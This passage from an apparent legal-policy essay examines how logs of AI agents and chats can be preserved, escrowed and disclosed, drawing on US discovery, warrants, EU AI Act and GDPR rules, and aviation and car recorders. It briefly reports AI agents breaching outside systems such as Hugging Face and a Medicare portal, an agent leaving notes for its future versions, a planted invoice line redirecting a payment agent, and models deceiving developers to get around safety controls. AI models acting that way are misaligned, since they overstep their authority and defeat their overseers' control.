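But a law that closes the log to nearly everyone would make it even harder for claimants to get evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that AI companies and their customers often resist disclosure on grounds of privacy, trade secrets or cost. Claimants then can't justify their request without the evidence they are requesting. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. The paper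 proposes a test based on relevance, proportionality, necessity and whether another type of access would provide the same information.

The publishers could afford at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings to get their evidence, but a supplier who has lost $84,000 can't. The supplier would also probably sue only the payments firm, and courts are more reluctant to force disclosure from a developer that isn't a party to the case. An escrow law could list the records that somebody harmed by an agent is entitled to see, so the supplier wouldn't have to argue for each one.

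### Warrants for prompts

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts. Federal agents were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had entered. One was a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The agents gave OpenAI the two prompts and asked who owned the account and what else it contained. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but the agents identified their suspect mainly from other details he had let slip.

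The main federal law on such requests is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Parts of the Act still let investigators get older messages without a warrant. However, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers now generally insist on one for the contents of messages. A subpoena is enough for basic account details such as a name and payment method. Investigators with a warrant don't have to notify the user, and a judge can forbid the provider from telling them. Investigators can also make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without asking a judge.

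The Act bars covered providers from giving message contents to private litigants, even under subpoena. Congress wrote it with email and remote storage in mind, and courts haven't settled whether it covers a chatbot, which answers messages instead of carrying them to someone else. If it does, the supplier's lawyer generally can't get the session from the developer without the payments firm's consent, and would have to demand it from the firm instead.

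### From Carpenter to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment limits government searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they have shared that information with a company. This third-party doctrine could easily have covered everything people type into a chatbot. But in *Carpenter* (2018) the Court declined to apply it to records of a phone's location, because carrying a phone is close to unavoidable and its location over several days reveals a great deal about its owner.

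The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which asks a company for data about every phone in an area. This one covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union. Google first supplied anonymous data for the hour around the robbery, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

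The Court held that the police conducted a search, even though they obtained only about two hours of data on Chatrie's movements. It rejected the argument that he had given Google the data voluntarily, because Google repeatedly urges users to switch the feature on. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) points out that police therefore needed a valid warrant, but the Court left lower courts to decide whether theirs was valid.

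*Chatrie* doesn't settle whether investigators need a warrant for AI chats, but courts will probably require one for personal chats. The Court compared location history with emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them, and a chat is much more like a document than a list of dialled numbers is. The government could argue that a phone records its location automatically, while a chatbot user chooses each word and sends it to a company for a reply. The case for requiring a warrant is weaker for a payments agent's log because it mostly contains a company's business records, which grand juries routinely subpoena.

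### Searches that begin with a phrase

In a reverse keyword search, police ask a company who searched for particular words. After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, police asked Google who had recently searched for the house's address, and the answer led them to three teenagers. The Colorado Supreme Court held in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search history, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In December 2025 the leading opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. That opinion relied on users having volunteered their searches to Google, so it looks less secure after *Chatrie*.

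The ChatGPT warrant was also a reverse search, though an unusually narrow one, because probably only one person had typed both prompts. A search for everyone who asked how to get past a company's payment checks would include auditors, students and novelists, most of whom would never learn of the search. *Chatrie* implies that such a search needs a warrant, but leaves open how a warrant that names no suspect could show probable cause against everyone it covers.

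Police could easily find out who asked about a subject if the sealed log's custodians can look up any phrase in an encrypted index, but this would be almost impossible if custodians had to open every session. Indexing only payment references and similar identifiers would let the supplier find the right session while preventing police from searching by subject.

### Chats after a death

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. Because both sides had the text, they could argue about what it meant.

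In another case, the family didn't have the full chats. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of some of his ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his belief that people were conspiring against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December and accused it of withholding the complete chats. This raises a privacy question because the chats were Soelberg's, but his mother's estate was suing. Still, OpenAI was the defendant, and a defendant shouldn't decide which conversations the other side may read.

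A custodian could take that decision away from the company, and a judge could read the chats privately before releasing any. These cases are also the best argument for escrowing ordinary chats, where words alone can cause harm. But ChatGPT already keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, so the evidence exists in most such cases. A rule on who may see a dead person's chats would therefore help families more than a new log of everyone's chats.

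### Privilege

People also ask chatbots about their own legal problems. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a financial executive accused of a $150 million fraud couldn't withhold documents he had prepared with Anthropic's Claude, even though he later sent them to his lawyers. *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) reports that one of Rakoff's reasons was Claude's privacy policy, under which users agree that what they enter isn't confidential. Prosecutors had also argued that Claude isn't a lawyer and that no lawyer had asked the executive to use it.

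The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was suing without a lawyer. The judge treated it as preparation for her case and reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, so using it didn't count as disclosing the material to anyone. The two rulings can be reconciled because the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own lawyer, while the executive had lawyers who hadn't asked for the work. If privilege depends on confidentiality, people might have a stronger claim to it over a sealed log, since the provider can't read it.

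Investigators should also expect the other side to ask for the prompts they used in their own tests. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers wanted to use results from tests they had run on Claude. The court ordered them to produce all the prompts and outputs their investigators and witnesses had used after the suit began, including failed attempts. An expert who replays the payment agent 100 times with the hidden line and 100 times without it should therefore keep all 200 results.

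### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Regulators can demand records without suing. On 4 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself". Such a letter warns a company that a case is likely. Although it is not a court order, courts can punish companies that destroy evidence after receiving one. If OpenAI had applied its usual 30-day limit for business customers' data, it would have begun deleting the breach transcripts two days after that report.

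California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at the start of October. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. If a company refuses to comply, the state must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can object there. OpenAI says it has sent notices about its models' behaviour to 100 outside organisations, any of which might want the same records.

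These demands concern a company's own conduct, and the breach transcripts contained no customers' chats. If the agents had belonged to customers, a subpoena could also have covered those customers' text, and only OpenAI would have been in a position to object.

### What an escrow law should close and keep

The existing routes differ most in how much a judge does before anyone reads the log.

| Route | Test | Does a judge approve it first? | Does the user find out? | Who can object beforehand? |
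|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery from a company being sued | Relevance and proportionality | Only if the parties disagree | Usually not, unless the user is a party | The company; ChatGPT users who tried failed |
| State investigative subpoena | Relevance to an investigation | No | Usually not | The company |
| Warrant for one account | Probable cause and a specific description | Yes | Often only after charges | The company; the user can challenge the evidence later |
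| Reverse search | Unsettled | Usually | Rarely, unless police suspect them | The company |
| Preservation letter | None fixed | No | Usually not | The company |

An escrow law should close the log to ordinary discovery and to subpoenas that no judge has approved. Anyone who wants a session would have to show a judge that it probably contains evidence about a particular AI incident. This rule would have stopped the publishers' request for 20 million chats. The drawback is that it would sometimes protect a wrongdoer, for example if the payments firm's log contained proof of tax fraud. But investigators could still obtain the firm's accounts and emails, and few companies would keep a complete log if any opponent could search it. The law should also bar reverse searches of what people typed.

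Warrants and regulators' access should remain, provided a judge approves each opening of the logs. Preservation demands should stay quick and easy, because saving a session doesn't reveal it to anyone, but they should name particular sessions and expire unless renewed. Wang's order had neither limit and covered a large share of ChatGPT's users for more than four months.

The biggest gap is in notifying users. The company usually learns of a demand for logs and can object, but its interests differ from its users'. The custodians should tell the people whose text an order would expose, unless a judge finds that telling them would endanger an investigation. When there are too many people to tell, the judge could appoint a lawyer to argue for them.

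The law also needs to let accused people request logs. Suppose the payments firm blames an employee for typing in the wrong account number. The police may see no need for the log, and the firm may prefer to keep it sealed. The employee should be able to ask a judge directly for the log of the 3 March session, because it may be the only evidence that the number came from the invoice.

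## Laws that require logs to be kept and laws that require deletion

A judge can release the 3 March session only if the payments firm recorded it and still has it. No US law specifically requires the firm to log its agent's work, although federal prosecutors have begun to ask about such records. EU law will require logs from some AI systems, but it also limits how long companies may keep personal data and how much of the public's communications a government may order them to store.

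### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Some safety components of products such as medical devices are also high-risk. The invoice agent can empty the firm's bank account, but paying suppliers isn't on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the agent even if the firm were in Europe.

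Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have three purposes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*: spotting risks and major changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the company that builds the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a firm that builds an agent for its own use on someone else's model can be both provider and deployer.

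Article 12 specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other systems, the Act leaves the provider to work out which events are relevant. A hiring system might log the time and the applicant's score but omit the CV as the model received it.

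*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what. A record of those responsibilities would help an investigator find out whether anyone at the payments firm was meant to approve new accounts. But Article 12 never mentions such details, so it is harder to read the law as requiring them.

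Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The duty covers only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* for providers and the European Commission's *Article 26* page for deployers. A firm that uses a model through an API doesn't control the developer's copy, so the developer could continue to delete that copy after 30 days.

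Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical hiring system built on another company's model. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), warns that a firm in this position may struggle to get the technical information it needs to prove that it complies. The Act does require the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. That contract would be a sensible place to ask for the exact model version and the other data needed for replay.

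Six months would be long enough for the invoice case, because the supplier would have until early September to demand that the firm preserve the session. But none of these three Articles requires a company to seal its logs, deposit their hashes or give a key to an outside custodian, so an ordinary readable log would be enough.

### When the duties apply

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the logging duties because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their regulators.

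| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in logging and keep the logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

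Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps the original date for incident reporting under Article 73 but postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Some hiring systems could therefore run without the required logs well after December 2027.

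### Reporting an incident after the log has gone

A serious incident under the Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. An $84,000 loss might count as serious harm to property, but a company could easily argue that it doesn't.

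The provider normally has 15 days to report. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. All these periods start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If Article 73 covered the invoice agent, a report on 5 May would be on time, but the developer would have deleted its copy by 2 April.

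After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would apply to a developer that wanted to retrain the model during its own investigation. It doesn't cover logs that expire on their usual schedule, so investigators would have to rely on the six-month rule for those.

For the most capable general-purpose models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out a looser duty to document relevant information about serious incidents and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity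 breach. They also promise to describe, as far as they can, the outputs that led to an incident and the inputs behind them, and to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But they can only start documenting an incident once they know about it, and the relevant inputs may no longer exist by then.

Companies have been slow to tell the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Victims can't send a preservation demand about an incident they don't know about, so if notice takes a month, a log kept for 30 days may already have been deleted.

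OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and began an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, since it caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a stronger power for supervising products whose makers also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It can order the company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The Office may use data it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act. This restriction is much closer to an escrow scheme's limits on use than anything in American discovery, but it binds only the AI Office, so a court could still order the company to produce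 the same records.

### Why California did not require a report

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

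The law's definition helps explain their conclusion. A loss of control meets the definition only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm meets it if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can meet it without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hugging Face lost credentials and private data, but nobody was hurt.

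Laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the beginning of 2027 set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout.

GovAI recommends extending these laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify what data developers must preserve. The last proposal would fill the gap LaRoche identified in the state laws. Internal tests are a good place to start because their logs contain no customers' conversations. A law could require developers to keep the complete transcripts, the assembled inputs, the model version and the weights. If it required only "relevant records", the developer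 would decide what was relevant before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

### The Justice Department's test for company records

On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge companies' control of AI. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided, warned about and did, and of what the AI system did.

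The memorandum gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given how risky the use was, and whether the company kept other evidence. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

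The DOJ memorandum creates no new legal duty and doesn't require any particular "recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). An AI system's unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself make a company guilty of a crime. Under most laws, weak controls don't either, but the memorandum gives the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law relevant to payments firms, as an exception.

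Even so, the guidance will probably change what companies keep. Prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges, so a company that can't explain what its agent did faces a greater risk of being charged. The payments firm could still use a developer's API with zero retention if it kept a good log of its own. A firm with no log anywhere would have to argue that the risk was too small to justify one, which is hard when its agent can send $84,000 to a stranger.

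A sealed log would meet only part of this test. It would let investigators reconstruct events, but companies also get credit under the memorandum for detecting problems early enough to fix and report them, and a firm can't detect problems using a log it can't read. Robinson also points out that it is unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that deleted records to comply with privacy law.

The US government requires less of its own agencies. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that an agency doesn't create a federal record merely by using an AI platform. It may create one if it relies on the output in a decision, but it can destroy some of these records as soon as it no longer needs them. That is reasonable for a draft press release, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that decides benefit claims, because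 an applicant might not challenge the decision for months.

### Storage and purpose limits in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use information about identifiable people. Under the AI Act, the GDPR continues to apply unchanged. An invoice can contain a contact's name or a sole trader's bank details, so if the AI Act covered the payments firm's agent, both laws would apply to the firm's log.

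Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for the data requires, but the regulation doesn't set a number of days. If an organisation keeps the data to investigate disputed payments, it could base the retention period on how long suppliers usually take to complain. It could defend six months fairly easily, but it would struggle to justify ten years if nearly every dispute arose within a year.

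The purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to state why it collects data and generally not to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A log kept to investigate incidents shouldn't be used to rate employees or train a model. The rule has exceptions, and a court can sometimes order disclosure for another purpose, as the American court did with ChatGPT's logs.

A company also needs a legal basis for keeping personal data, such as a statutory duty. A law requiring companies to keep the full input for six months would provide one, but Article 12 of the AI Act is vaguer and requires logging of events relevant to certain purposes. A company that stores every prompt and chain of thought may therefore need its own justification for keeping the extra material, usually by showing that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people whose data is in the log.

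Encryption is a useful safeguard, but the GDPR almost certainly still applies to the log because the custodians can decrypt it. People can still ask for a copy of their data or, in some circumstances, ask the firm to erase it. Providing a copy would be awkward because the firm can't search text it can't read. Erasing a session is easier because the firm can destroy every copy of its wrapped key. The firm can refuse to erase data that a law requires it to keep or that somebody needs for a legal claim, so the dishonest recipient of the $84,000 couldn't use the GDPR to erase the evidence.

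These rules may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case reported that the proposal was still being negotiated after the AI Act amendments took effect.

### The EU Court's rulings on blanket retention

The GDPR limits what a company may choose to keep. A government that orders companies to log AI conversations must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice has interpreted this requirement in many cases about telephone and internet records.

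A 2006 EU directive required telecoms companies to store data on everyone's calls, emails and internet connections for between six months and two years. The data showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down. It accepted that the data could help fight serious crime but found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive covered people with no link to any crime, set no objective limits on who could use the data, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access.

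Several countries kept similar national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that EU law prohibits general and indiscriminate retention of this data, even to fight serious crime. A country could order targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people or places concerned to serious crime. It also had to require independent approval before access, except in urgent cases, and notice to those affected once this would no longer harm the investigation.

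*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) added exceptions to the ban on general retention. A government may order general retention for a limited period, subject to independent review, if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A government may also require companies to keep the IP addresses from which people connect for a limited time, and may order them to quickly preserve data they already hold. The Court applied the ban to companies that host online content as well, so not being a telephone company wouldn't by itself exempt an AI provider from these principles.

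In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German data retention law despite its shorter retention periods. The law required location data to be kept for four weeks and other communications data for ten, but the Court found that even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. The supplier in the invoice case took 48 days to complain, which is only 22 days less than the ten-week period.

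The 2024 ruling, in a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, was more permissive. It concerned a French agency that used internet addresses to identify people suspected of illegally sharing films and music. The Court allowed general retention of those addresses even for this relatively minor offence, but companies had to keep them in "genuinely watertight" separation from other data, so that nobody could combine the two into a profile of someone's private life. The agency also needed independent approval when linking a name to the files a person had shared might reveal something sensitive.

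This is the best legal argument for escrow, because the Court considered technical design when judging how serious the intrusion was. But the Court also treats storing data as an intrusion, even if nobody ever looks at it. And the 2024 case involved names and internet addresses, which reveal much less than the text of a conversation.

### Whether people write differently

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court also worried that retention would make people feel they were under constant surveillance. There is some evidence that feeling watched changes what people do. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic had been rising, but it dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013, and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a drop in Google searches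 for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

These studies measured real behaviour, but people were reacting to news of spying, not to a sealed record. A 2008 German survey is more relevant because it asked about the country's new retention law. About half of the roughly 1,000 respondents said the law would keep them from contacting a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug advice service by phone or email. Opponents of the law commissioned the survey, and people often overstate what they would do, so the true figure was probably lower.

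ChatGPT kept growing while OpenAI was under orders to save deleted chats. OpenAI put its weekly users at about 500 million in spring 2025 and 800 million that October. Logging is therefore unlikely to drive large numbers of people away from chatbots, but people may have kept using ChatGPT while leaving out the questions that worried them most. An AI company could test the effect of escrow by telling some randomly chosen users about ordinary storage and others about escrow, then comparing how many in each group ask about health or legal trouble. Without such a test, the idea that escrow would reassure people is only a plausible guess, and it would reassure them only if they trusted the custodians.

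### Two possible logging duties

The Court's tests give quite different results for a duty to log every AI conversation than for a duty to log businesses' AI agents that can move money or change important systems.

| Test | Every AI conversation | Businesses' high-risk agents |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a link between the records and the harm? | None for nearly all users | Yes, the agent can cause the harm directly |
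| Who is covered? | Almost everyone who uses AI | Certain firms, and people who appear in their records |
| What does the log reveal? | Private thoughts, health, politics and relationships | Mostly business dealings, with some personal data |
| Would a narrower rule work? | Often, since saved chats can be frozen after a complaint | Less often, since nobody may notice a bad payment for weeks |

A general duty to log AI conversations would probably be unlawful in the EU. Like the 2006 directive, it would cover people with no connection to any incident, but it would also store what they wrote. The Court found in 2014 that the directive did not affect the essence of the right to privacy because it didn't allow anyone to learn the content of communications, and that reasoning would not apply to a log of all AI conversations. The Court also didn't accept the difficulty of knowing in advance which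 phone calls will matter as a reason to keep records of everyone's, which weakens the same argument for logging AI conversations. A government might invoke the national security exception during a specific threat, though the Court created that exception for communications data and requires an end date.

A logging duty limited to businesses' high-risk agents has a much better chance than one that covers everyone. EU financial law already requires investment firms to record phone calls and messages about clients' orders, generally for five years, and to tell clients about the recording. That duty covers an activity that can cause large losses, and it doesn't require telephone companies to record everyone. A law on payment agents could be similar if it specified the fields to log, the retention period, and the grounds on which a judge may open a session's log.

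It is harder to decide whether the logging duty should cover personal assistants. An agent that books a medical appointment and pays the deposit can move money, but its log may reveal an illness. If the duty covered every agent with a payment tool, it would cause many of the same problems as logging all conversations. The law could exempt agents that people run for themselves. It could require a clinic to keep a record of its booking agent's payment step and the text that led to it, but let the clinic delete the rest of the conversation.

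## Limits on retention and use: flight recorders and car data recorders

A law that requires logs from payment agents has to specify how long firms keep the logs and what anyone may do with them. Aviation regulators have faced both questions since the 1960s, when voice recorders first went into cockpits. Carmakers have faced them more recently, and their answers are less settled.

### The two-hour loop

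A cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms and engine noise. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest audio. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). The US later required at least two hours.

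A bad crash usually cuts power to the cockpit voice recorder, which stops it with the last two hours of audio intact. After a milder accident, somebody has to stop it by hand. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 on Alaska Airlines flight 1282, and the pilots landed safely back in Portland. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker. *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (Cyprus Mail, 2024) quotes Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, as saying that a maintenance team went to get the recorder at "about the two-hour mark". By then it had recorded over everything the investigators wanted. The NTSB's final report called for airline procedures to save the audio, and for 25-hour recorders in new and existing aircraft.

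Everyone on flight 1282 knew at once that something had gone wrong. When people don't realise how serious an event is, a looping recorder is even more likely to overwrite the evidence. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers understood how close the crew had come to disaster, the recording had been overwritten. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten the audio, and had counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

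US airliners built since 16 May 2025 must keep 25 hours of recordings, and airlines must refit older ones by May 2030. A 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, but replacing the recorder in an existing one costs about $25,000 before any other changes. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), written by an industry committee, calls for exceptions for older aircraft and suggests extending the deadline to 2033. Text logs are much cheaper to lengthen. At 0.4 MB for a 100,000-token run, 90,000 runs take up 36 GB, which fits on a memory stick. Storage costs hardly matter, so retention periods for AI logs should be based on privacy.

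### The terms pilots accepted

When the recorders were first proposed in 1963, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US union, asked that recordings be used only to investigate accidents and not be disclosed publicly. ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) says that the final rule kept recordings out of the regulator's own enforcement cases but did not stop airlines from using them for discipline. According to an FAA rulemaking document, the union later supported flight recorders on the understanding that they were only for accident investigation.

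Somebody broke that understanding after a Delta airliner crashed on takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, and television news played the cockpit tape. Pilots were furious, and Congress tightened the law in 1990. Under section 1114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the NTSB may not publish a cockpit recording. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of its other factual reports come out.

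Section 1154 of the U.S. Code restricts the use of recordings in court. A party that wants the recording must ask a judge, who first listens to it privately. The judge may release it only if the party can't get a fair trial with the available transcript and needs the recording to get one. The judge must then limit its use to that case and to people who need it, and seal any part that becomes evidence. The NTSB's report is inadmissible in a lawsuit for damages.

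ALPA wanted to keep recordings away from litigants altogether, but Congress was worried about the right to a fair trial. The union also failed to stop prosecutors from using them. Nor could it stop airlines from using them to discipline pilots, except where a union contract forbids it. The FAA doesn't control what an airline does with a recorder once the airline gets it back. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, says airline staff have listened to crews' conversations for internal purposes, and it wants pilots to keep their erase button. Thirty-seven commenters on the 25-hour rule raised privacy concerns. Some feared that pilots would speak less openly to each other, which could cause accidents.

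The fair-trial test would work well for a sealed AI log. In the invoice case, the judge could first give the supplier a short extract covering the hidden line and the payment, and unseal more of the log only if that wasn't enough. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, a committee that usually includes the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to each recording and writes the transcript. Experts for the supplier, the payments firm and its employees could similarly prepare the extract together.

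A sealed log also has an advantage over a cockpit recorder, because the employer can't play it back. But the employer might obtain the contents during a lawsuit, and most office workers have no union contract to protect them, so the law should bar employers from using the contents to discipline workers over unrelated matters.

Some proposals would copy aviation's emphasis on prevention. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy wrote for Utah. Officials, developers and industry experts would look for root causes, and companies in the state's AI testing programme would pledge to publish the findings. This is a good way to learn from incidents, but the supplier also wants to recover $84,000. The aviation law offers a reasonable compromise because it keeps investigators' conclusions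 out of damages trials while still allowing access to the underlying evidence.

### Event data recorders in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually inside the computer that controls the airbags. It continually overwrites a few seconds of data on things like speed, braking and seat belts, and saves them when it detects a crash. If an airbag inflates, the recorder locks the data so it can't be overwritten. US rules called for five seconds of pre-crash data, but in December 2024 the road safety regulator decided to raise this to 20. The recorder captures no sound or video, so it reveals very little about anyone's life.

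Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in the recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs their consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical help and research that doesn't identify people. The Act covers data held in the recorder, so it doesn't settle who can see the much larger amount of data that many cars send to their manufacturers.

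### The data Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. It then sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its cameras and software had detected. Philip Koopman, an engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), said that a Tesla "phones home after the crash".

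Starting in May 2023, the victims' lawyers asked Tesla for this data. Tesla searched its servers for two index numbers, found neither, and told the lawyers it had never received the full snapshot. But it had held the data all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

The lawyers found this out only because the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker working for the lawyers examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. The car had marked its snapshot for deletion, but within minutes he found key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because that could have overwritten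 the evidence.

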